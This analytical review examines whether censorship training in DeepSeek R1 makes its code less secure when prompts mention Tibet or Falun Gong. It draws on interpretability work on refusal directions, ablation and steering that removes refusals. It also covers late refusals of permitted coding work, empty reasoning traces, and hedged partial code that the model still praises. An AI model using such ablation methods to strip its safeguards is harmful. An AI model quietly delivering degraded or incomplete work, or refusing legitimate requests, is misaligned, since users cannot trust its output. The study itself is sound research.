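If the refusal direction is (0, 1), its cosine with the coding direction (1, 0) is 0. The activation moves to (10, 3), and its coding component stays at 10. If the refusal direction is (−0.6, 0.8), the cosine is −0.6. The activation moves to (8.2, 2.4), and its coding component falls to 8.2, although the model may still be far from refusing.

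| Refusal direction | Plain | With trigger | Plain, after ablation | With trigger, after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), cosine 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| (−0.6, 0.8), cosine −0.6 | 10 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

In the overlapping case, ablation removes the difference between the two prompts but makes both worse, because it also deletes the component of −6 that the plain activation already had along the refusal direction. A drop in coding scores after ablation is therefore evidence of overlap, but it does not show that a trigger phrase does harm.

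The damage depends on the size of the push as well as the cosine. With a cosine of −0.05, the same push would lower the coding component by only 0.15. This arithmetic is simplified, because coding ability does not lie along a single direction and later layers combine directions in ways it doesn't include. A cosine near zero at one layer therefore makes damage less likely but doesn't rule it out.

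### Whether a model registers a sensitive topic

Greg Frank's *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* is the most detailed study of these directions for Chinese political topics. Frank examined nine open-weight models from five developers: four Qwen models, a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, two GLM models from the Chinese company Zhipu, MiniCPM4.1 from OpenBMB, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini as a Western comparison.

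Frank first used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a prompt is politically sensitive. Trained on 24 sensitive prompts and 24 matched controls, the probe was 100% accurate for all nine models at every layer tested.

The 100% accuracy of Frank's probe shows nothing about censorship, because a probe with thousands of adjustable numbers and only 48 examples to fit can separate almost any two groups. The probe also reached 100% when distinguishing food from technology, and even after Frank shuffled the labels at random.

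In a better test, Frank trained the probe on five of the six topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer ranged from 93.8% to 100% across eight models. With shuffled labels, accuracy on unseen prompts fell to about 50%, which is chance. The models therefore have a general representation of political sensitivity. The distilled R1 had the lowest score, and its weakest topic was Xinjiang, at 75%.

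But a model can have this representation without censorship training. Phi-4-mini, for example, scored 99.0%. Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese model that Frank added for some comparisons, also represents sensitive topics but refused none of the political prompts in English. Models presumably learn from ordinary pretraining text that Tiananmen and Tibet are contentious. Finding that R1 represents the word "Tibet" in a coding prompt therefore would not show that the prompt had activated anything from its censorship training.

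### Political and safety directions

If political avoidance and ordinary safety refusal used the same direction, the much larger research literature on safety refusals would apply directly to censorship. Frank compared a political direction, defined as the difference between sensitive and control prompts, with a safety direction, defined as the difference between harmful and harmless prompts and estimated from 120 pairs.

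In Qwen3-8B, the distilled R1, Phi-4-mini and Yi, the cosine stayed between −0.14 and 0.07 at every depth measured. For comparison, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. The exception was GLM-4-9B, where the cosine was 0.93 in the early layers and fell to around zero in the late ones.

Even the GLM result depends on the choice of prompts. When Frank defined the political direction with a broader set, the early cosine dropped from 0.93 to 0.16, with a confidence interval that included zero. The estimates also depend on sample size. Yi's cosine was 0.83 in an earlier estimate from only eight safety pairs, but fell to 0.06 with the larger sample.

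These results seem to conflict with a study of two other kinds of refusal. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusing because the model cannot know the answer with refusing because answering would be unsafe. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts. Each set has one prompt for each kind of refusal, and each of those is paired with a nearly identical prompt that the model should answer.

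Son and colleagues tested six models. In all of them, the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. A probe trained on safety refusals also identified knowledge refusals 80% to 86% of the time, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals only 58% to 63% of the time. The two kinds separated clearly only in the last layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model determines that it will refuse before it determines the reason.

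The difference in method may explain the apparent conflict. Frank's political direction comes from comparing topics, whether or not the model refused, so it mostly captures what a prompt is about. Son and colleagues compared prompts that the models refused with closely matched prompts that they answered, which more closely isolates refusal. Two topics could have unrelated directions and still trigger the same refusal mechanism later in the model's processing. One of Frank's results also hints at this, since ablating the safety direction in Qwen3-8B weakened the model's political censorship even though the safety and political directions were almost at right angles.

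If coding overlaps with that shared machinery, any reason for refusing, political or not, could degrade the code. That would be consistent with the large increase in flaws that the Washington Post reported in code written for the Islamic State. But Son and colleagues didn't test political prompts or coding tasks.

### Removing the political direction

Frank reports that ablating the political direction in four models ended refusals in all of them and produced accurate answers in three: GLM-4-9B, the distilled R1 and Phi-4-mini. Ablating unrelated directions, such as those for sentiment or formality, had little effect on refusals, so the refusals did not end merely because the model was disturbed.

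The evidence that ablation restores factual answers is weaker than this summary suggests. In the hand-graded set, 15 of 32 responses were accurate before ablation and 17 were accurate afterwards, while evasive answers fell from six to four. The distilled R1 had refused only 2 of 48 prompts before ablation, so there was little refusal to remove. The safer conclusion is that ablation did not damage these models' factual answers.

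Qwen3-8B, by contrast, stopped refusing after ablation, but 72% of its answers were confabulated, or made up. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign of the 1950s. About 39% of its answers gave the wrong event, 20% the wrong date and 14% generic filler. Another 19% were garbled, and only 1% were accurate.

Part of this may be due to the force of the intervention. Frank's version of the ablation formula multiplies the deleted component by a strength $\alpha$:

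$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}})\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is the direction being ablated. A strength of 1 exactly removes the component along that direction. For Qwen3-8B, Frank used strengths from 2 to 20. A strength of 2 reverses the component, and a strength of 8 reverses it and makes it seven times as large. Ablating the safety direction produced no wrong events, which is some evidence against the size of the push being the whole explanation. But the push is proportional to the component already there, and the model's activations on questions about Tiananmen may have a much smaller component along the safety direction.

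Frank thinks Qwen3-8B stores facts about an event along the same direction that marks the event as sensitive, so deleting that direction also deletes the facts. This entanglement shows that a direction involved in political avoidance can carry information the model needs for something else. Here, however, that information is about the sensitive topic itself, which a coding task may not involve. For example, writing a database script for a customer in Tibet doesn't require any facts about Tibetan history.

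Frank did not test code generation or report how much the political direction overlaps with coding alone. The nearest figure, in an appendix, is an overlap of about 7% with directions for maths, coding, reasoning, writing and safety combined. Frank removed this overlap from the political direction before some ablations. Frank estimated the direction for each ability from only eight prompts, the same sample size that had given the wrong answer for Yi.

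### From registering a topic to refusing

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) traces how Qwen3-8B goes from detecting a sensitive topic to refusing. It focuses on attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The signal that a prompt is sensitive forms in layers 15 and 16. A head in layer 17 then attends to the sensitive word, whereas on matched neutral prompts it attends mostly to punctuation. Heads in later layers, particularly 22 and 23, strengthen the signal towards refusal.

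No single attention head controls refusal. Disabling the one in layer 17 weakened five of the six later heads that Frank checked, but replacing its activation with one from a neutral prompt closed only about 1% of the gap between sensitive and neutral prompts. In Phi-4-mini, disabling the equivalent head left all 30 refusals in place, and disabling 26 heads together reduced them to 18. Refusal activity is spread widely enough that it could plausibly affect other tasks.

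The refusal signal was also present while the model was still reading the prompt, so a system prompt that mentions Tibet could activate it before R1 writes any code. But Frank found that the same keyword produced signals of different strength depending on the wording around it. "Tibet" as a customer's location may produce a much weaker signal than "Tibet" in a question about independence. All the experiments used prompts about the sensitive subject itself or plainly harmful requests, so they don't show how strong the signal would be in a coding task.

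### Coding when refusal is weakened or strengthened

If refusal and coding overlapped heavily, suppressing refusal should change a model's coding scores, as in the two-dimensional example. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) suppressed political refusals in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They computed a direction that separates refusals from answers, then pushed the model's activations away from refusal while it ran. On 340 sensitive questions about China, the refusal rate, which also counted answers that repeated the approved line, fell from 92.35% to 23.82%.

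The model's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests, fell from 95.73% to 93.90%, a difference of three problems. Across all eight versions of the intervention, the score never fell below 93.29%, and two smaller Qwen models each lost one problem. The intervention did more damage to the large model's score on a set of engineering questions, which fell from 76.88% to 67.70%.

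Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, likewise found that refusal can be separated from measured code-generation ability.

The separation is less clear in reasoning models. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) ablated a refusal direction in four such models, including two distilled versions of R1. Scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value. This suggests that refusal and reasoning overlap in the kind of model CrowdStrike tested, although the reasoning tests did not include coding.

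Some of this damage may come from the way the direction was ablated. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) compared ablating a refusal direction throughout a model with ablating it only in the few components that matter most for refusal. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the narrower ablation harmed general ability no more than the broad one. The difference was biggest in Phi-4-mini, where the broad ablation did the most damage. A large drop after ablation can therefore overstate how much refusal and other abilities overlap.

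All of these experiments weaken refusal, whereas a trigger phrase would strengthen it, though perhaps not enough to cause an actual refusal. The closest test of that is on maths. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into thousands of components called features. They found one feature in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini that promotes refusal and held it at a high value.

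When O'Brien and colleagues raised a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 82.5% to 70.0%. It fell to 35.6% when they raised the feature further. The model did not refuse any of the benchmark questions, so refusal activity can make a model worse at an unrelated task while it goes on answering, as the entanglement explanation requires. But O'Brien and colleagues held the feature at a high value throughout, whereas a single word in a prompt might raise it only slightly or briefly. García-Ferrero and colleagues also pushed their model towards refusal, but in that experiment they measured only how often it refused.

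Like the hidden tests in R1's training, HumanEval does not check security, so a stable score is good evidence that the model still writes working code but weak evidence that the code is as secure as before.

### What refusal training does to coding scores

Another approach is to train a model to refuse and then test whether its code gets worse. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one set of models with a refusal-only objective, and these models scored between 4.3 and 12.2 points lower on HumanEval. Whether this shows that learning to refuse made their code worse depends on the baseline they were compared with.

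They study how to protect a model when a customer fine-tunes it on harmful data. They trained each of five models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. In the refusal-only variant, the models also learned to produce a complete refusal to eight other harmful prompts. The full method added an objective called anchoring to the same refusal training, which kept the probabilities for the first token of the reply close to those of the original model. The gap of 4 to 12 points is between these two variants, both of which include refusal training.

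| Version of the five models | Average HumanEval score |
|---|---|
| Original | 41.95% |
| Harmful training only | 38.17% |
| Harmful training and refusal training | 40.73% |
| Harmful training, refusal training and anchoring | 48.41% |

*SAVeR²* measures the safety tax against the original models. By that measure, the refusal-only models lost 1.2 points on average, but this change also includes the effect of the harmful training. Comparing them with models that had only the harmful training isolates the effect of the refusal training, and the refusal-only models scored 2.6 points higher. Most of that gain came from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and Tian and colleagues trained each variant only once, so the results don't establish that learning to refuse improves coding, though they also give no evidence that it does harm.

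Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) provide better evidence of harm in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*. They trained three distilled versions of R1 on harmful requests paired with refusals, using the dataset from *Safety Tax*. When the training changed all of a model's weights, its scores fell in maths, science and coding.

They then repeated the training with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and adds a small adjustment to some of them. The models became about as safe as before but kept most of their reasoning and coding ability. The 14-billion-parameter model still lost a little on both coding tests, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved. This suggests that much of the loss comes from how widely the training changes the weights, and that a model can learn to refuse without such broad changes.

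The order of training can matter too. Son and colleagues taught models safety refusals and knowledge refusals, one after the other. Models kept their general ability when knowledge refusals came first, but lost a substantial part of it when safety refusals did.

None of these studies put a trigger phrase in the coding problems, so they measure a general loss and not spillover tied to a topic. LoRA's arithmetic shows why the two can come apart. In its smallest form, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman found sufficient, a layer with weights $W$ turns an activation $\mathbf{h}$ into

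$$W'\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{h} + s\,(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{b}$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale and training sets the vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$. The added term is zero unless the activation has a component along $\mathbf{a}$, and whatever it adds lies along $\mathbf{b}$.

If plain coding prompts have almost no component along $\mathbf{a}$, the model writes the same code as before and its HumanEval score doesn't change. But if the word "Tibet" adds a component along $\mathbf{a}$, the layer's output shifts along $\mathbf{b}$, and the code may get worse if later layers use that direction for programming. A model could therefore pass every ordinary coding test and still write worse code when the topic appears. R1's training may not have worked this way, but the example shows that general coding scores can neither establish nor rule out the effect CrowdStrike reported.

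### Activity during a coding task

The claim's third premise is that what a model learned in censorship training becomes active during an unrelated coding task. Some indirect evidence supports this, since models register sensitive words while reading a prompt, and a refusal signal can begin at that point. But the signal depends on the surrounding wording, and models without censorship training also register the topic.

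The fourth premise, that this activity makes the code worse, has less support. The maths results for Phi-3 Mini show that such harm is possible, but the political refusal experiments on Qwen are evidence against it as far as whether the code works. Nobody in either line of research measured security.

The missing measurement is the strength of the refusal direction during a coding task that carries a trigger phrase. For one task, it is the difference

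$$\Delta = (\mathbf{h}_{\text{trigger}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{plain}})\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

averaged over many tasks and compared with the same quantity for a neutral place such as Norway. If Tibet raised the refusal direction no more than Norway did, the third premise would fail for that direction. If Tibet raised it more, the premise would gain its first direct support, and researchers could check whether the tasks with the largest increase also had the most vulnerable code.

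Most of the directions described here come from activations at the last token of the prompt. To learn whether they affect code, researchers would also have to track activity along them through the reasoning trace and the program, because a signal that fades before R1 writes its first database query is unlikely to affect that query. They should also include a direction for answers that follow the approved line, since Frank found that newer Qwen models mostly give such answers instead of refusing.

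A smaller, distilled version of R1 would suffice for the measurement, in place of the full 671-billion-parameter model. CrowdStrike saw similar biases in a distilled version, and Frank has already extracted political and safety directions from a 7-billion-parameter one.

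## Reasoning that is skipped or abandoned

Political avoidance could also affect R1's code through its reasoning trace, which anyone running the model can read without measuring activations. On sensitive subjects, the trace can end as soon as it begins, so R1 answers without reasoning (thought suppression). R1 can also write a full trace, often with a plan for the program, and then decline to help (late refusal).

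Thought suppression could lead to insecure code. For example, when R1 reasons about a login page, its trace may include a step for hashing passwords (scrambling them so that a thief can't read them), which it then carries out in the code. Without a trace, it has to write the page in one pass, and the page may work but store readable passwords.

Thought suppression is the only one of the two failures that could explain the insecure programs CrowdStrike reported. A late refusal produces no program, and R1 did not flatly refuse requests for Tibet.

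### Empty traces on political questions

R1 produced an empty trace for all of the roughly 10,000 prompts that Naseh and colleagues collected, whether it refused or gave an answer that followed the approved line. But they kept only prompts that R1 censored, and their definitions of both kinds of censorship included an empty trace, so this doesn't mean that R1 skips its reasoning on every sensitive question.

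Another of their tests gives a better estimate of the rate, using 30 questions for each of 96 sensitive categories. R1 censored all 30 questions in 66 categories, and more than 90% of the questions in 86. The rate was 77% for the Dalai Lama and lowest, at 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign of the late 1950s. R1 usually skips the trace when a user asks directly about these subjects.

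R1 censored fewer of the original prompts after they were translated, with rates of 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Translation keeps the subject of a question, so the subject alone doesn't determine whether R1 skips its reasoning.

Changing the task had a bigger effect. Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to summarise or translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. They saw no censorship in either task, although the texts contained far more political material than the phrase "based in Tibet". A coding request is also an instruction to carry out a task, so this is evidence against thought suppression as the cause of the insecure code. It isn't conclusive, because they would not have counted an empty reasoning trace followed by a good summary as censorship.

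Even direct prompts on censored subjects don't always produce an empty trace. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from articles censored in China. They got no answer on 12, and on all the others R1 wrote a trace that mentioned the topic. They used DeepSeek's online service, and many of their topics were milder, such as public health and the environment, so their results don't contradict those from the local copy.

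### Whether an empty trace causes refusal

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, studied thought suppression in a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of R1. This distilled model censored only 0.15% of the prompts collected by Naseh and colleagues. Rager, Wendler and colleagues compared 150 refusals with 150 other responses. The trace was empty in 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the responses with an empty trace were refusals.

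These figures imply that about 64% of non-refusals also had an empty trace. Some of these were answers of three sentences or fewer to harmless questions, and others were longer replies that followed the official Chinese position. An empty trace is therefore a poor predictor of refusal.

To test whether an empty reasoning trace causes refusals, Rager and colleagues took 100 harmless questions that the model normally answers and forced it to end its trace immediately. It refused three of them, including one about types of tea. The same learned response probably produces both the empty trace and the refusal, rather than the empty trace causing the refusal.

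They also compared the model's scores for "Sorry" and "Okay" as the first word of its answer. The difference was 3.43 times as large after an empty trace as after normal reasoning, and they concluded that skipping the trace makes refusal more likely. That conclusion holds only if "Sorry" already had the higher score after normal reasoning, because if "Okay" did, a larger difference would make refusal less likely.

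The model answered 97 of the 100 questions, so a model that skips its reasoning usually still produces an answer. This must be true if skipped reasoning is to explain the insecure code in CrowdStrike's Tibet result. Rager and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were worse, and they did not examine coding requests separately.

### The Taiwan experiment

Naseh and colleagues came closest to a causal test of spillover when they trained a small model to censor questions about Taiwan. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 worked examples of reasoning, then repeated the training with up to 30 extra examples. Each extra example paired a question about Taiwan with an empty reasoning trace and an answer that followed the approved line.

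With 30 extra examples, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%). With ten, it censored 82%, or 98.5% if all ten used the same refusal sentence instead of answers that followed the approved line. The model also began to censor questions in other sensitive categories, which none of the extra examples covered.

Its scores on mathematics and science changed little:

| Version | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | MATH500 (maths) |
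|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 16.7% | 33.8% | 77.0% |
| No Taiwan examples | 16.7% | 41.9% | 84.6% |
| 1 example | 10.0% | 41.9% | 81.0% |
| 2 examples | 20.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 examples | 23.0% | 46.0% | 82.2% |
| 10 examples | 20.0% | 44.9% | 81.0% |
| 20 examples | 16.7% | 43.0% | 82.8% |
| 30 examples | 20.0% | 43.4% | 81.2% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, every version trained with Taiwan examples scored 1.8 to 4.6 points lower than the version trained without them. However, training with one example was associated with as large a drop as training with 30 examples, which suggests that the version without them had a lucky training run. Repeating each run several times would show whether the drop is real.

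The spillover appeared on a separate set of biology, chemistry and physics questions, which the model more often answered without a reasoning trace as the number of Taiwan examples increased. Naseh and colleagues note that such answers aren't necessarily wrong. They named coding as one of their main measures of performance but ran no coding benchmark.

Because the versions differed only in the added examples, this is good evidence that censorship training can make a model skip its reasoning on unrelated questions. But the added examples trained the model both to give the official position on Taiwan and to leave the reasoning trace empty. The model may have learned to skip its reasoning from the empty traces alone, in which case 30 questions about gardening with empty traces would have had the same effect.

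The science questions also contained no trigger phrase, so the effect was general, like the safety tax. Skipped reasoning could explain a gap between prompts that mention Tibet and plain prompts only if R1 skipped its reasoning more often when Tibet was mentioned. This is plausible because censorship spread from Taiwan to related political subjects, but the experiment included no task that combined a sensitive name with ordinary work.

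The proportion of these examples in the training data may also matter. Thirty examples made up about 3% of this model's training set, and DeepSeek has not published how many of R1's roughly 800,000 examples were political.

### Late refusals for Falun Gong

CrowdStrike found the clearest late refusals when R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong. In the reasoning traces for these requests, R1 had written a detailed plan, often with system requirements and pieces of code. Occasionally it noted that Falun Gong was a sensitive group and that helping might violate policies, then continued, "Let me focus on the technical aspects." After the reasoning, it replied only that it could not assist with the request.

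CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch". It ran the raw weights with no external filter, so the behaviour does come from the model itself. But the term suggests a separate device installed to stop the program, whereas the same network writes the reasoning trace and the answer, one token at a time. Ordinary refusal training could produce this pattern by making an apology likely at the start of an answer.

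Western reasoning models also sometimes refuse coding tasks that they could complete, though much less often. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on security-sensitive programming. None refused when the whole request came in a single message. When the request developed over several messages, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 2.7% of the time and OpenAI's o3 refused 0.8%. These refusals concerned risky functions, such as running code supplied by a user, rather than the customer's identity.

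The Falun Gong traces are also evidence against thought suppression. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong more often than for any other group except the Islamic State, so if any trigger phrase made it skip its reasoning while coding, "Falun Gong" would be a likely candidate. In these traces, R1 still reasoned at length about the programming task. But the company described only traces that ended in refusal, so the programs R1 did write for Falun Gong or Tibet might have had shorter traces or none.

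### The boundary between trace and answer

A late refusal seems to show R1 changing course at the last moment, but the tendency to refuse may have been there earlier without appearing in the text. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, measured this tendency in reasoning models as they responded to harmful requests. They trained a probe that converts the activation $\mathbf{h}$ at any token into a refusal score between 0 and 1:

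$$P(\text{refusal}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are numbers learned from examples, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

In several poorly protected models, including distilled versions of R1, the score rose early in the trace and stayed high, then fell sharply over the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. The model then answered the harmful request. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Better protected models showed little or no cliff, and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

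Part of the high score may have reflected the subject matter rather than a tendency to refuse, because the examples of refusal all came from harmful prompts and the examples of compliance from ordinary conversations. However, the drop in the score at the boundary is related to what the model does next. When Yin and colleagues disabled a small set of attention heads that lowered the score there, harmful answers fell below 10%. Ending the trace early also made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

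This looks like the reverse of the Falun Gong case, where R1 planned to help and then refused, but in both cases the trace was a poor guide to the answer. Qiu and colleagues found another mismatch on 72 of their 646 topics, where R1 reasoned about the topic but gave an answer containing none of the prompt's keywords. They suspected censorship, though with DeepSeek's online service they could not rule out a filter between the trace and the answer.

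The Falun Gong refusals have two possible explanations. The tendency to refuse may have been high throughout the reasoning trace, even while R1 wrote a helpful plan. R1 would then have refused when the tendency stayed high after the trace ended, and written the program when it dropped. Alternatively, the tendency may have been low during the trace and risen only at the start of the answer, where R1 had learned to begin refusals.

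This matters for insecure code because R1 often drafts parts of the program in its trace. If refusal activity was high from the start, it could have affected those drafts, much as raising a refusal feature lowered Phi-3 Mini's maths scores. If it rose only at the boundary, the drafts should be sound and any new flaws should appear only in the final program. Comparing the code in the traces with the code in the answers would help distinguish these cases. Yin and colleagues used harmful requests, not political ones, so their results don't show which explanation applies to R1.

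### How much reasoning improves security

Thought suppression can explain the Tibet result only if R1's code is much less secure without reasoning. CrowdStrike reports that reasoning models wrote more secure code on average than other models of the same size, but gives no figure for the difference. In other studies, the effect of reasoning ranges from a large benefit to a slight harm.

Veracode (2025), a software security company, found the largest difference in a test of 80 coding tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 70% of the security tests. GPT-5-chat, a version without reasoning, passed 52%, according to MSP Channel's *Why LLMs are plateauing*. The two versions may also differ in training, so reasoning might not account for the whole gap. In Veracode's 2026 results, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*, reasoning models passed 56%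 and other models passed 51%.

Reasoning has a smaller benefit for DeepSeek's own models. Rawal and colleagues tested each program for function and security. DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first, produced working and secure programs 39.8% of the time and working but insecure ones 9.9% of the time. For R1, which does reason first, the figures were 44.4% and 10.7%. R1 wrote more working programs, but the share of them that were insecure was almost the same, at 19.4% compared with 19.9% for V3. Switching on reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered that share from 22.5% to 19.9%.

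Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A.S.E*, concluded the opposite, that reasoning can make code less secure. They removed vulnerable code from real software projects and asked models to fill the gap. V3 scored 40.9 for security and a May 2025 update of R1 scored 38.0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 46.7 without reasoning and 44.7 with it.

However, these scores appear to count code that could not be added to the project as a security failure, and this happened more often with R1. Dividing each security score by the share of usable code adjusts for this. By this estimate, about 52% of V3's usable code was insecure, compared with 49% of R1's. With reasoning, the insecure share also fell for Claude Sonnet 4, from 62% to 56%, but rose by about one point for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

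*Compared to What?* (2026) tested models with and without built-in reasoning on infrastructure code, the scripts that set up servers and networks. On simpler tasks, reasoning reduced the density of flaws by 13.2%. Removing reasoning would therefore raise it by about 15%, compared with the 43% rise in CrowdStrike's headline result. But the models used a median of only 29 reasoning tokens on these tasks, so longer reasoning might have helped more. Prompting a model to think step by step, without built-in reasoning, made no significant difference.

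### Shorter or less careful traces

R1 might also write a shorter trace than usual or devote less of it to security. Some shortening seems to have little effect on whether code works. In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), removing about half of a stored trace caused no significant loss of accuracy in the comparisons tested.

Security may suffer more when a model skips reasoning. *SecReason* (2026) found that models draft insecure code early in the reasoning trace and can repair it before answering if something points out the flaw. A model that stops reasoning after the first draft could therefore produce a program that works but still has the flaw.

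*SecPI* (2026) found that the quality of a model's reasoning about security correlates strongly with the security of its code. A model can mention security in its trace and still write insecure code. *SecReason* found security terms in 17% to 67% of the traces behind insecure programs on one benchmark, depending on the model. If R1 spends part of its trace on whether it should help a Tibetan customer, it may check the code less carefully. No published study has compared R1's security reasoning with and without a trigger phrase.

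### How often R1 would have to skip its reasoning

These measurements make it possible to estimate how much skipping would produce CrowdStrike's result. Let $f$ be the share of programs that R1 writes without reasoning, and let $V$ be the vulnerability rate. If the trigger phrase affects the code only by making R1 skip its reasoning more often, the rise in the vulnerability rate is

$$\Delta V = (f_{\text{trigger}} - f_{\text{plain}})\,(V_{\text{skipped}} - V_{\text{reasoned}})$$

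For example, if R1 always reasons on plain prompts but skips its reasoning on half of the Tibet prompts, and it writes vulnerable code 10 percentage points more often when it skips, its rate of vulnerable code will be 5 points higher on the Tibet prompts.

The table shows how often R1 would have to skip its reasoning to produce the headline rise of 8.2 points, or the 4.4 points that remain after comparison with a control system with no specified location. It assumes that R1 never skips its reasoning on plain prompts. "Impossible" means that even skipping it every time would not be enough.

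| Source of the estimate | Security gap (points) | Needed for 8.2 points | Needed for 4.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-chat, Veracode and MSP Channel | 18 | 46% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Lian and colleagues | 6.7 | Impossible | 66% |
| Reasoning and other models, eSecurity Planet | 5 | Impossible | 88% |
| R1 and V3, Lian and colleagues | 3.5 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Rawal and colleagues | 2.6 | Impossible | Impossible |
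| R1 and V3, Rawal and colleagues | 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible |

Only the GPT-5 gap is large enough to explain the headline result, and even that estimate is generous because GPT-5 failed 30% of its security tests, while R1 wrote vulnerable code on 19% of CrowdStrike's plain prompts. If skipping the reasoning multiplied the odds of a flaw by the same factor for R1, its rate would rise from 19% to about 34%, a gap of nearly 15 points. R1 would then have to skip its reasoning on 56% of the Tibet prompts to explain the headline result.

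The table could also underestimate the effect. GPT-5-chat, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude with reasoning switched off normally answer without a trace, whereas R1 normally reasons first and may do unusually badly when it doesn't. If half of R1's programs without a trace were vulnerable, it would need to skip its reasoning on only 26% of the Tibet prompts. Nobody has published how often R1's code is vulnerable without a trace, but researchers could measure this by forcing R1 to leave the trace empty on ordinary coding tasks, as Rager and colleagues did with harmless questions.

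R1 would have to skip its reasoning on at least 10% of the Tibet prompts to produce the whole 8.2-point rise, even if every program it wrote without reasoning were vulnerable. That would be about 25 empty traces among 250 responses, or about 114 if the GPT-5 gap applied. If CrowdStrike kept the traces, it could check this by counting the empty ones.

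## Hedged, incomplete and cut-off code

Even when R1 reasons normally and agrees to help, it can write a program that leaves out part of what the user asked for. Most tests count such a program as an answer, so it doesn't show up in the refusal rate, and a judge may grade it as insecure because of the missing part.

### Partial answers and truncated ones

Hedged partial compliance means that a model does only part of a job without refusing it. In code, it might leave a comment such as "add authentication here", omit a component without mentioning it, or write a toy version. A toy login page might compare the password with one fixed string instead of looking up the user's account.

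Reward-based training could teach a model to hedge. Suppose a developer adds a helpfulness score to a safety score, each from 0 to 1, and a request is close to a forbidden subject. To illustrate with made-up scores, a full answer might get 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a refusal 0 and 1.0, and a partial answer 0.6 and 0.9. The partial answer has the highest total, 1.5, so training makes partial answers more likely. Nobody has shown that R1 learned to hedge this way.

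Placeholders alone are weak evidence of hedging, because models also write them in response to plain prompts when a task is long or the user leaves out a detail such as a database address. They suggest hedging only if they are more common when the prompt contains the sensitive phrase. Even then, the cause might be something other than learned avoidance, such as a preference for some customers over others.

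Truncated output stops before the program is complete, usually because the response has reached a length limit. If that limit covers the reasoning trace as well as the answer, truncation can depend on the topic. Suppose the limit is 8,000 tokens, and R1 normally uses 3,000 for the trace and 4,500 for the program. If a mention of Falun Gong leads it to use another 1,000 tokens considering whether to help, the program loses its last 500. A judge might then find that the program lacks an access check that R1 would have written with more room. CrowdStrike does not state its length limit or how its judge graded unfinished programs.

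### The PayPal script

CrowdStrike published two examples of bad code from R1. The first is a PHP script for PayPal payments, written for "a financial institution based in Tibet". Without that phrase, R1 wrote a version that CrowdStrike calls secure and ready for production. With it, R1 put secret values directly into the code, used an unsafe method to read data supplied by users, and produced invalid PHP. Its response still described the script as following "PayPal's best practices".

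Little of this looks like hedging. The secret values could be placeholders for the user to replace, but the code for reading data is complete and uses an unsafe method. A hedged answer also tends to admit its limits, whereas R1 recommended its own script.

Truncation could explain the invalid PHP if the error was at the end of the script, such as an unclosed bracket or half a line. But if R1 praised the script after writing it, as models usually do, a length limit did not cut off the script.

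The script is consistent with ordinary error. R1 wrote vulnerable code on 19% of plain prompts, so even if naming Tibet made no difference, R1 would sometimes write secure code for the plain prompt and vulnerable code for the one that names Tibet. The probability of this is at most 0.81 × 0.19, or about 15%. Among 250 such pairs, CrowdStrike could expect up to 38 examples like this one and about as many where only the plain prompt produced vulnerable code.

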